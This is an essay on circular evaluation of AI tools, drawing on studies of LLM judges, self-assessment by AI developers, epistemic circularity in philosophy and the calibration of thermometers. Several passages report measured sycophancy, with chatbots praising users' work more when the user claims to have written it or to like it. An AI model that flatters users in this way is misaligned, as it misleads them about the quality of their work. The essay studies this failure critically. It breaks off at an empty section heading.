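# Using a technology to assess itself: circular evaluation of AI tools and the search for independent evidence

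## What it means to assess a technology with itself

Inside-the-loop evaluation means assessing a technology with the technology itself, or with judgement that its use has already shaped. Suppose a writer has used a chatbot to edit her drafts for a year. She pastes in a draft next to the chatbot's revision and asks whether its edits improve her writing. The chatbot replies that they do and gives reasons. She reads the reasons, compares the two versions again and agrees.

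Her habit is ordinary. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that in June 2025 writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of all writing messages asked for changes to text the user had supplied.

She may well be right that the edits help her drafts. But her two answers are weak evidence, because she might have got the same ones if the edits had done nothing or had made the drafts worse. Philosophers call this pattern epistemic circularity, which means supporting the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source.

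### What would answer the writer's question

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. They then train it further to produce responses that count as good, and Chatterji and colleagues note that this stage can use a second model to grade the first model's responses. When the writer asks the chatbot to assess its edits, the model generates the assessment by the same process that generated the edits. It has no access to what her readers thought unless she supplies it.

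That process tends towards praise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) collected feedback from an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without an added remark from the user. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive than with a neutral request in 79.5% of comparisons when the user claimed to have written the piece, and in 94.7% when the user claimed to really like it. A remark that made no difference would give about 50%. Instructing the model to put accuracy before agreement lowered both figures to about 65%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged which feedback was more positive, so this measurement is also partly circular.

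The writer lacks ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome that someone can check a verdict against. Some tasks have it. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor. For 15 and 20 it must return 5, and anyone can run it to check. She then asks what "good" would mean for an essay. The nearest thing to ground truth for an essay is the judgment of readers or editors, which is slow to collect and varies from reader to reader.

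Flattery seems more common where there is no answer key. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) counts praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. By that measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% of responses to chemistry questions. A draft is closer to the moral reasoning tasks because it has no answer key either.

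The writer could get better evidence from a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who or what gets the tool. Suppose she tossed a coin for each of her next forty assignments, used the chatbot for heads and worked alone for tails. Chance would spread easy and hard assignments across both sets, so a large difference in how editors received them would be hard to explain without the chatbot. The tails assignments are the control group, the people or tasks that go without the tool. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such an experiment with 57 software developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long each one took.

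The control group has to match the question. In a second part of their research, Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails alone, get feedback from one of four versions of a chatbot, and revise. The emails improved by an average of 0.296 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with no detectable difference in final quality between the versions. This design can compare the four versions, but it cannot show how much the feedback itself helped, because nobody revised without it and rereading one's own email may also raise the score by a fraction of a point.

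The writer has none of this, only a self-report of how she thinks the tool affects her work. Self-reports are easy to collect and sometimes the only evidence available, but METR warns that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

### Where the problem arises

The most familiar case is a person judging a tool they work with, as the writer does. They rely on their own taste or memory to judge it, and a year of using the tool may have changed both.

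The same difficulty arises without a user when the assessor is an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. A research team might have two chatbots summarise a thousand articles and ask a third model which summary of each article is better. The worry here is that the judge and the chatbots learned from similar text and by similar methods, not that anyone's taste has shifted.

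Some developers use their own models to assess their own models. *How People Use ChatGPT*, written mostly by people who worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used language models to sort messages by topic and estimate how satisfied users were. It also checked the classifiers against public conversations and compared the satisfaction scores with direct user feedback, which is more than many such reports offer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes an index of how much of its own research and development Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure for August 2026 was 26%, and the company derived it from internal records such as Slack messages.

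Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reasonably argues that public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from within the companies. Outsiders don't have access to internal records such as Anthropic's Slack messages. But this means the companies are assessing themselves, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

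These situations overlap. When the writer asked the chatbot about its own edits, she used it as an AI judge, and then checked its answer against her own judgement.

### Why people ask AI to judge AI

The most obvious reason is cost. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) observes that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale. A model can produce ratings quickly for little money. In Huyen's example, a person may have to spend hours on a book before judging a summary of it, while a model needs seconds.

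The volume of material can rule out human review altogether. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions of its AI agents in August 2026. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. Reading every flagged transcript, at ten minutes each, would occupy more than 400 people full time. Privacy can also rule out human review. Chatterji and colleagues classified about a million ChatGPT messages by machine so that no person would have to see them.

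Using AI to evaluate AI is hardest to argue against when few people can check the output. Huyen writes that most adults can spot a first-grader's mistake in arithmetic, but very few can find the error in doctoral-level mathematics. She compares the evaluator of a system working at that level to a student marking the teacher's solution. In an article from the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research says that people who have no ground truth tend to defer to a model that they think can decide. A wrong verdict is also hardest to catch in these cases.

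Human evaluation is an imperfect alternative. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how language researchers use human raters and found that only around half of the papers included the guidelines the raters followed. Readers of the other papers cannot tell what a rating of "good" meant. Still, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) treats human experts as the upper bound for quality and trust, and attributes the spread of AI judges partly to their "perceived high correlation with human judgments".

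The use of AI judges has spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. Fewer than 1% used AI judges before 2023 and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the AI judge against people. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises most evaluation pipelines for either treating the judge's output as ground truth or patching it with rules of thumb.

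Yang and colleagues had language models read the papers, which resembles the practice they criticise, but they then had researchers label 110 of the papers by hand. The models' combined answer on whether a paper used an AI judge matched the human label in about 95% of cases. Readers can put some trust in the 46% figure because the models' error rate was measured against human labels.

### Four faults that people run together

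"Circular" covers at least four different faults, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

A shared error is a mistake made by both a judge and the system it evaluates, so their agreement hides it. In a study of automated job interviews, *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), one family of models wrote the synthetic candidates' answers and produced most of the reference judgements. The paper acknowledges that agreement with those references cannot establish that an assessment of a candidate is correct. If the models overrate confident phrasing, for example, the answers will contain it and the reference judgements will score it too highly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden answers did not change.

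New test questions do not remove this fault. Chen and colleagues distinguish independent tasks from an independent grader, and new tasks scored by the same family of judges may provide only the first. Consistency does not help much either. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), a model audited another model's work on AI-written peer reviews, and two runs of the auditor agreed on 96.9% of labels. The paper still lists circularity as a remaining risk, rightly, because a model that repeats its verdict may be repeating its mistake. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that high agreement between models is insufficient because "reliability does not imply validity".

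If using a tool alters how people judge it, the standard changes between one assessment and the next. Huyen describes an application whose coherence score rises from 90% to 92% in a month. The application may have improved, or somebody may have fixed a typo in the AI judge's instructions and made it more lenient. People's criteria also change as they see more outputs, according to Zahra Ashktorab of IBM Research in the Notre Dame-IBM article. The altered judgement is not necessarily worse, since a writer may learn from a chatbot to notice slack paragraphs she used to miss. But her approval in January then reflects a different standard from her approval in December. Shared error can occur without any change in judgement, since an editor who has never used a chatbot can overrate smooth sentences just as a chatbot does.

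An assessment that loses its comparison with work done without the tool can be biased for or against the technology, even if nobody judges badly. METR's experiment measured time spent on a task, which does not depend on anyone's taste, but between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though METR thinks a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also played a role. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the "AI disallowed" group. METR concluded that its data gave an unreliable signal and probably understated the benefit of the tools, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

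The assessor's interest in the result is the oldest of these problems and is not specific to AI. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reasons that companies cannot audit their own accounts. The paper offers its own method as the remedy, so it also has a stake. An interested assessor can report every number honestly and still choose which numbers to collect and when to publish them. Switching to a disinterested assessor does not remove shared error if the new assessor grades with the same model.

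The writer's case contains all four, to different degrees. Shared error is the most direct, because one model made the edits and then judged them. She could ask it whether it was flattering her, but models are poor at judging that too. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 0.700 at identifying what human annotators had marked as excessive praise, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Altered judgement is likely after a year, though her story doesn't show how far her taste has moved or in which direction. She also read the chatbot's reasons before she looked at the drafts again, so her agreement was hardly independent.

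She also lacks the comparison, because she wrote her drafts from before the chatbot when she was less experienced and working on other assignments. She has an interest in the answer, since she would like the year to have been well spent, and so does the chatbot's developer, who would like her to keep using it. The developer's interest can affect her only through the chatbot's training, but there the incentive is real. In a separate study of 200 people who discussed policy questions, Naveed and Fain found that the accuracy-first chatbot earned a mean satisfaction of 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the same model without special instructions. They could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone, but a developer that trained for satisfaction would move away from the accuracy-first version either way.

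The Notre Dame-IBM researchers advise against using the same model both to generate and to judge. If the writer followed that advice and asked a rival company's chatbot, she would avoid the first developer's interest and perhaps some of the shared error. But her own taste would be the same, and she would still have no draft from the past year that she had written alone.

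## What circular support can and cannot prove

Using a rival company's chatbot would not free the writer from circularity altogether. She would still rely on her own eyesight to read its verdict and her own reasoning to weigh its reasons, and no one, including her, has ever tested those faculties without using them. So circularity alone can't be enough reason to dismiss an assessment, or we would have to dismiss nearly everything people believe.

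### A track record that perception supplies

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is a track-record argument, which relies on perception to check perceptual beliefs. For example, someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and a second person looks and sees it. If 97% of a large and varied sample of such beliefs turn out true, perception looks reliable, but only because people used perception to check them. Cameras and successful predictions don't avoid this circularity, because someone has to look at the photograph or observe that the prediction came true.

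Alston distinguished this from logical circularity, where the conclusion is one of the premises. No premise about a goldfinch states that perception is reliable, but the person using the argument assumes it, since she would have to appeal to the reliability of her senses if anyone kept challenging her premises.

He nevertheless thought that such an argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a perceptual belief is justified whenever it rests on experience in the usual way and there are no strong reasons against it. Then a person can gather her premises and draw the conclusion without first establishing that perception is reliable. Some philosophers demand that she justify the reliability of perception first. Alston replied that this demand would never end. If experience needs the support of a justified belief that experience is reliable, then experience plus that belief should need the support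 of another belief, and so on.

The argument cannot convince a person who really doubts her senses, because she will also doubt its premises. At most, it can give an explicit reason for relying on the senses to someone who has always done so without thinking about it.

Alston saw that this offered little reassurance. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could argue the same way: if the ball is reliable, its record, as read from the ball, shows that it is. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell good sources from bad ones, but both can have this kind of track record.

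Alston's defence also doesn't apply to every source. He called a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that same source. Perception, memory and reasoning plausibly qualify. A chatbot doesn't, because the writer can show her drafts to editors who have never used one. "Everybody has to trust something" is therefore a fair defence of relying on eyesight but a poor defence of relying on an editing tool, although it gains some force where the output is too difficult for most people to check.

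### The gas gauge

Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example of circular support in 2000, and Titelbaum analyzes it in detail in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne drives a car with a gas gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence for or against its reliability. She reasons as follows.

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She trusts the gauge, so she believes that the tank is full.
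3. She puts the two beliefs together: on this occasion the reading matches the tank.
4. She does the same on many other days, with other readings, and gets a match each time.
5. She concludes from the unbroken run of matches that the gauge is reliable.

A driver might test her fuel gauge by comparing its reading each day with her belief about how full the tank is. If she gets that belief from the gauge and never checks the tank with a dipstick, she will record a match every day, even if the gauge is stuck on "full". Philosophers call it bootstrapping when she concludes from these matches that the gauge is reliable.

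Vogel used the example to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and the gauge happens to be reliable too. Combining two beliefs is safe, and generalising from a large sample usually works. Under reliabilism, each step is acceptable, so the conclusion must be too. Vogel took that as a reason to reject the theory.

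Titelbaum shows that the problem can arise without the generalisation in step 5. In his variant, Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She looks at it once, reads "full", believes that the tank is full, notes that the reading is correct and deduces that the gauge is always right.

The writer could do the same with a year of edits. Suppose she accepted 300 of them because the chatbot recommended them, and now counts them all as good edits in its favour. Her count only measures how often she trusted the chatbot. If she had read each edit aloud and rejected 80, the count would be slightly better evidence about the chatbot, because she would have judged each edit partly by how it sounded to her.

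Abandoning reliabilism doesn't remove the difficulty. Stewart Cohen's *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010) describes a familiar dilemma. Justifiably trusting perception seems to require a prior justified belief that perception is reliable, but getting that belief seems to require perception. Cohen had argued in 2002 that any theory on which a source can give a person knowledge before she knows it is reliable makes knowledge of its reliability too easy, because she can then reason like Roxanne. He called this the problem of easy knowledge. A theory that requires her to check the source first faces the ancient problem of the criterion, because she needs some known truths to check the source, and she needs a source she has already checked to know those truths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has a completely satisfactory solution.

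### What is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning

Michael Bergmann's answer depends on the reasoner's state of mind. If someone believes that her colour vision is faulty, or has thought about it and can't decide, her doubt undermines every belief that rests on colour vision. An argument built from those beliefs cannot restore her justification for trusting her colour vision, and Bergmann calls this kind of circularity malignant. Circularity can be benign for someone who has no such doubt and no reason for one. He follows Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher who held that people know through common sense, without inference, that their faculties are reliable.

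By that standard, most circular assessments of AI tools are malignant, because anyone who asks whether a tool works has already raised the doubt. The writer also has a specific reason for doubt, because chatbots have a measured tendency to praise. But Bergmann's distinction doesn't fully explain the gas gauge case. Roxanne doesn't know whether her gauge is reliable, but she doesn't doubt it, and her reasoning still looks worthless.

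Ernest Sosa defends some circular support by dividing knowledge into two grades. Animal knowledge is a true belief produced by a reliable process. Reflective knowledge also requires that a person's beliefs form a coherent view, including a view of where her beliefs come from and why those sources are reliable. Such a view is bound to involve some circularity, which Sosa does not consider a flaw. Cohen and James Van Cleve object that this still makes knowledge too easy, since Roxanne can acquire her animal knowledge exactly as before and then gain coherence from it. Their objection is stronger for a chatbot, because it can produce an edit, a reason for the edit and a list of criteria for good edits that all agree, and this agreement is weak evidence if they had little chance to conflict.

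*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* draws a distinction that is easier to apply, between foolish or dogmatic uses of a source to assess itself and critical ones. Using a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability is foolish, since it is obviously unreliable, and trusting a witness solely because he says he is trustworthy is dogmatic. But the paper allows that someone can use a witness's long and detailed testimony to assess his reliability, if she does so critically. Long testimony gives a liar many opportunities to contradict himself. Roxanne's gauge gives one reading at a time, and she records the readings in a way that prevents any of them from counting against the gauge.

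Titelbaum's diagnosis centres on that last feature. He calls an investigation "no-lose" when the investigator starts with no justification for the conclusion, knows that the investigation won't justify her in rejecting it, and knows that the investigation will justify her in accepting the conclusion if it is true. He argues that, apart from some odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification permits no-lose investigations.

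He illustrates it with a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening telling tales of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincingly invented if it is false. The king knows the jester will obey, because the penalty for disobedience is death. The rumour is in fact true, and so is every tale the king hears, but he has learned nothing about the rumour because he ordered the favourable evidence himself. A user does something similar when she tells a chatbot to list the ways it has improved her work.

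Vogel had considered a version of this idea and found a counterexample. A person who asks himself whether he is conscious can only get the answer yes, yet he surely knows that he is conscious. Titelbaum replies that the person had never lacked justification for believing this, so the check doesn't meet the first condition. That seems right, and it shows why the condition is needed.

Titelbaum suggests, without claiming a proof, that a theory can exclude no-lose investigations only in a few ways. It can deny that anybody is justified in anything, deny that justification carries over from premises to what they entail, grant people some unearned trust in their faculties, or hold that they can always tell when they lack justification. Reliabilists will dislike most of these options. That hardly matters to somebody assessing a tool, because she can apply the test without settling the theory. She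 only has to ask, before she starts, which result would make her think worse of the tool.

Jonathan Weisberg reaches a similar conclusion about Roxanne from a more general objection to using beliefs that came from the gauge as data about the gauge. Douven and Kelp (2013) reply in *Proper bootstrapping* that he goes too far in rejecting all reasoning of this type, and that some modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning. Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with it. Michael Cohen (2025), in *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, traces one defect to a misuse of perfect recall, which is roughly the principle that a reasoner keeps what she knew before.

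*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) suggests instead that using a questionable source to evaluate itself may be no worse than trusting that source on anything else. On this view, if the writer has no grounds to trust the chatbot about its own edits, she should also hesitate to trust it about a stranger's essay. This is persuasive for a gas gauge, but a chatbot could judge other people's writing fairly and still judge its own poorly, and only tests can show whether it does.

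### What a self-test is worth in numbers

Bayesian reasoning treats belief as a matter of degree and revises it by the rules of probability, which shows how much evidence each kind of test provides. If an instrument is equally likely to be good or bad, the odds that it is good are 1 to 1. After a test, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the share of good instruments that would give that result, divided by the share of bad ones that would. The percentages below are invented.

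Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. If using an instrument to assess itself always gives a favorable result, whether the instrument is good or bad, that result multiplies the odds that it is good by 1. A probability of 0.5 therefore stays at 0.5, however many times we repeat the assessment.

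A consistency test does better. It measures whether the instrument's answers agree when it does the same task twice. If 95% of good instruments pass and 70% of bad ones do, a pass raises the probability that the instrument is good from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 0.58.

Now suppose someone checks the instrument against outside answers, and that good instruments pass each check 95% of the time and bad ones 60%. One pass raises the probability that the instrument is good to about 0.61, hardly more than the consistency test does. But if the instrument passes ten independent checks, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, which brings them to about 99 to 1, or a probability of 0.99.

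| Test | Good instruments that pass | Bad instruments that pass | Probability of "good" after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-endorsement | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | cannot happen |
| Consistency test | 95% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| One independent check | 95% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Ten independent checks | 60% pass all ten | 0.6% pass all ten | 0.99 | 0.89 if exactly one fails |

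Repeating the consistency test can't do what the ten checks do. Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is vision that errs at random, which would contradict itself sooner or later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the errors might be systematic instead, in which case people would go on believing that their vision was reliable. If the 70% of bad instruments that pass are systematically unreliable, they will give the same wrong answer every time and pass every repetition. Even if every good instrument passed too, the probability that an instrument is good could never rise above 1 / (1 + 0.70), or about 0.59. The model that audited AI-written peer reviews passed a test of this sort when its two runs agreed.

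Only 5% of good instruments fail the consistency test, against 30% of bad ones, so a failure lowers the probability that the instrument is good from 0.5 to 0.14. That is a change of 0.36, compared with 0.08 for a pass. The difference depends on good instruments rarely failing the test and many bad ones passing it, which is usually the case when a tool checks itself. If a chatbot prefers the first draft on Monday and the second on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, it was wrong at least once, and we can tell this without an outside standard. If it prefers the second draft on both days, it may have been right both times or wrong both times.

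So a developer or user has good reason to run self-tests and act on failures, but it is a mistake to report a pass as if it were as strong evidence as a failure.

Titelbaum's rule also follows from the arithmetic. The probability before a test equals the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the consistency test, 82.5% of instruments pass and 17.5% fail, and the weighted average of the two final probabilities is again 0.5. A result can therefore raise the probability only if another possible result would have lowered it. Roxanne's check has only one possible result, so it cannot raise the probability.

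The calculation depends on two assumptions, one of which is the starting probability. Beddor (2026) thinks Bayesian tools can rescue reliabilism from the bootstrapping problem, but *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* also describes "irrational Ira", who is certain from the outset that the moon is made of green cheese. His beliefs obey the rules of probability, yet no evidence logically consistent with green cheese will ever change his mind. Beddor's remedy is to require that starting probabilities themselves reliably track the world. A milder form of Ira's problem is common. A user who starts at 0.95 because a year with the tool has gone pleasantly will still be at 0.76 after the tool fails the consistency test.

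The calculation also needs the pass rates. To know that 70% of bad instruments pass, someone must have tested a batch of instruments whose quality they knew by some other means. If the only source for those rates is the instrument under test, the reasoning is circular in the same way as Roxanne's.

### The pilot who may lack oxygen

A person's own reasoning can also be the suspect instrument. The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen have discussed a pilot who calculates that he has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. He then notices that at his altitude he may well be short of oxygen, so he rechecks his arithmetic, and it looks fine. But a lack of oxygen impairs reasoning, and people who suffer from it often feel clear-headed.

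If a pilot who may be short of oxygen rechecks his sums and finds no error, that is very weak evidence that he is thinking clearly, because an impaired pilot would probably find no error either. His feeling of clarity is no better evidence. He needs a check that doesn't depend on the reasoning in doubt, such as putting on an oxygen mask and then redoing the calculation, or having a controller on the ground do it.

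Christensen holds that the pilot should set his fuel calculation aside for a moment and ask how often people in his situation get such sums right. If the answer is half the time, he should not be confident that he can reach the airport. A serious objection is that if his arithmetic was in fact flawless, the fuel readings do show that he can make it, and Christensen is telling him to ignore a sound proof. But the pilot can't use the proof to settle whether it is sound, and if pilots in his situation trusted every calculation that felt right, many of them would die.

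Beddor gives a milder case with the same structure. Art sees a blue sculpture at an exhibition. The curator tells him that it is a white sculpture under hidden blue lights, and Art ignores her. She has confused it with another piece, and the sculpture really is blue. Beddor still counts Art's belief as unjustified. Art presumably thought that curators know their exhibits, so by his own standards her remark should have lowered his confidence, even though he was right. The pilot is in a worse position than Art, because the pilot has to judge the risk of impairment with the faculty that may be impaired, while nobody has questioned Art's ability to think about the curator's remark.

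If a year of using a chatbot has changed which sentences sound good to the writer, rereading her drafts is like the pilot rechecking his sums. But the pilot's altitude gives him a definite warning, which she doesn't have. Lack of oxygen also only ever makes reasoning worse, while a change in taste could be an improvement. The possibility that her judgement has shifted isn't enough to oblige her to distrust it, but evidence that such shifts are common among people who use these tools would be.

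### Is a model's verdict on a model always circular?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in a preprint, *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, that the usual design of AI agents makes a language model's verdict on another model's output circular, however good the models are. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database or a calculator, and using the results.

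Romanchuk and Bondar identify a real defect, which they call semantic laundering. A programmer can wrap a second language model in a tool called "risk assessor". When the agent sends it a task and the second model replies "high risk", the software files the reply as it would a database record, so a guess is treated as an observation. In one of their examples, a pneumonia diagnosis with a confidence of 0.65 enters the system as an observation, and the agent may then state it without qualification. If a conclusion needs three such guesses and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 0.27.

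They then offer a theorem that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions: the software treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same type of thing, it accepts tool outputs as observations regardless of what kind of tool produced them, and statements from language models can influence how firmly the system asserts something. In their proof, the agent produces a claim, a tool containing a second model generates a comment on it, and the software files the comment as an observation, which then helps decide the claim's status. The claim has therefore gained status from something that "the same epistemic process" produced. As a corollary, they call evaluation by AI judges structurally unsound unless the system labels the judges' verdicts as model output. They argue that a stronger judge would not help because it would still produce statements, not observations.

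The argument's weak point is the phrase "the same epistemic process". The assumptions require only that the two outputs have the same type in the software, and two statements can share a type but come from sources that make quite different mistakes. The preprint defines support for a claim as growing only through new observations or externally validated inference rules, and a language model's output counts as neither, so the conclusion follows by definition. The same definition would imply that a second doctor who reads the first doctor's notes and agrees with the diagnosis adds nothing, since she has made no new observation. But her agreement does add support if the two doctors tend to go wrong on different cases.

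Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. If the judge's errors differ from the model's, it might accept only 30% of the wrong answers, and its approval then raises the probability that an answer is correct from 0.5 to 0.75. If the judge shares half of the model's errors, it accepts 60% of the wrong answers, and the probability rises to 0.6. If it shares all of them, it accepts 90% of the wrong answers, and the probability stays at 0.5. All three judges are language models and satisfy the assumptions of the theorem equally well. They differ in how far their errors overlap with the model's, and researchers have to measure that overlap because it doesn't follow from any definition.

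So the strong claim does not follow. If "circular" means only that a model's verdict and a model's claim are the same type of statement, the theorem holds but doesn't show that the verdict is worthless. Romanchuk and Bondar are right about the weaker claim that passing a statement through a language model does not automatically preserve its support. They also give sound practical advice, which is to have software label each tool as an observer (reports the state of the world), a computation (transforms observations by fixed rules), or a generator (produces new statements). An auditor could then see which parts of a decision rest on measurement and which rest on statements a model generated.

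But the preprint's sample code permanently rates every generator as "weak", which discards information. A judge tested on a thousand cases with known answers deserves more weight than an untested one. The preprint also treats a database query as a plain observation, although a database can be full of model-written text.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is strongest on where the 90% and the 30% come from. No one can learn a judge's error rates from that judge alone, and a second judge helps only if someone already knows how often the second judge is wrong. Essays have no answer key, so there is no agreed standard to start from. Physicists faced the same problem when they had several thermometers and no way to know which was right.

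## How science has tested instruments without a prior standard

Anyone with ice and boiling water can mark 0°C and 100°C on a thermometer, but the readings in between depend on the liquid inside. When a mercury thermometer divided evenly between those two marks reads 50, an alcohol thermometer divided the same way reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. These figures appear in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the 2004 book of the same name by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science.

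### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Chang wrote the book because he got stuck on a question that looked easy. As he explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, nobody can trust a mercury thermometer without knowing that mercury expands evenly as it warms. The obvious test, plotting the volume of mercury against the real temperature, requires a thermometer people already trust. A good theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but testing the theory also requires a trusted thermometer.

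In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc thought he had found a way to test thermometers without a prior standard. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and reasoned that the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so a true thermometer should read 40. De Luc chose mercury because it read 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2.

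De Luc's calculation assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at every temperature, which nobody could check without a thermometer. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture was hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it was colder.

In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he changed how they were built, without trying to determine which thermometer was true. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, and air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of trapped air, filled to different densities.

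| Thermometers compared | Approximate temperature | Difference between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal and mercury in ordinary glass | 350°C | 6.5°C |
| Air at two densities | 340°C | 0.3°C |
| Air and another gas | 320°C | 3.0°C |

Regnault needed almost no theory to interpret these results, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. If two mercury thermometers in the same conditions read 360.5 and 354, at least one is wrong. The air thermometers passed the test, and Regnault decided to use only these above 100°C.

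Regnault's consistency test was better than repeating a measurement with the same instrument. A mercury thermometer would have repeated any error caused by its glass. Changing the glass could reveal that error through a disagreement between readings.

He ruled out the mercury thermometer as a general standard at high temperatures because its reading depended on who had made the tube. A stubborn defender of mercury could still have made one kind of glass the official one. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, points out that there is always another feature to vary, so an experimenter eventually has to judge that the agreement is good enough.

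Regnault did not prove that air expands evenly. If it expands unevenly but in the same way at every density, all air thermometers will agree and all will be wrong. His comparisons also stopped at about 340°C, as NYU notes, so they did not directly support using air thermometers in a furnace. He was also fortunate to get a clear result, because every type of thermometer might have failed his test, or two types might have passed while disagreeing with each other.

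A suspect instrument can be used in a test of itself if its errors are too small to change the outcome. Regnault used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes of his air thermometer, although he had discredited mercury himself. Chang defends this apparent circularity because the tubes held so little air that a mercury error there could hardly change the result, and because mercury and air agreed well at moderate temperatures. Besides, the test was whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had obtained them.

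### Using a rough standard to build a better one

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to investigate, and then correct it based on what they learn.

The earliest standard of temperature was the feeling of hot and cold. People then noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when they felt warmer and fell when they felt colder. Such a tube without numbers is called a thermoscope. People trusted it at first because it agreed with what they felt, but later they trusted it even when the two disagreed. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bucket, the water will feel cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope will give a single reading.

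Experimenters made a similar correction to the boiling point of water. Granados Mateo describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The airless water reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. The scale of De Luc's thermometer depended on the boiling point of water, yet he used it to show that water does not always boil at the same temperature. Experimenters eventually moved the fixed point to the temperature of steam at a set pressure, which was steadier.

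The thermoscope responded to the water in the bucket regardless of how the water felt to anyone's hands, so the two could conflict, and they did. This distinguishes the case from Roxanne and her gas gauge, though the two may sound similar because each new standard is initially justified by the old one.

Sometimes several weak standards support each other. The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. He had no proof that any of them was accurate in such cold, but they all gave about −40°C. Their agreement was better evidence than agreement among three alcohol thermometers would have been, because it is hard to see why a gas, a liquid and a pair of metals would all be wrong by the same amount.

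Iteration can also fail. Chang says that some starting points are dead ends, such as alchemy's search for gold and eternal life. When iteration succeeds, he claims only that the results converge and become stable enough to build on, not that they converge on absolute truth. This modesty seems right, because a community could refine a standard for decades and end up with one that is stable but wrong, unless something outside the standard could reveal the error.

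### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

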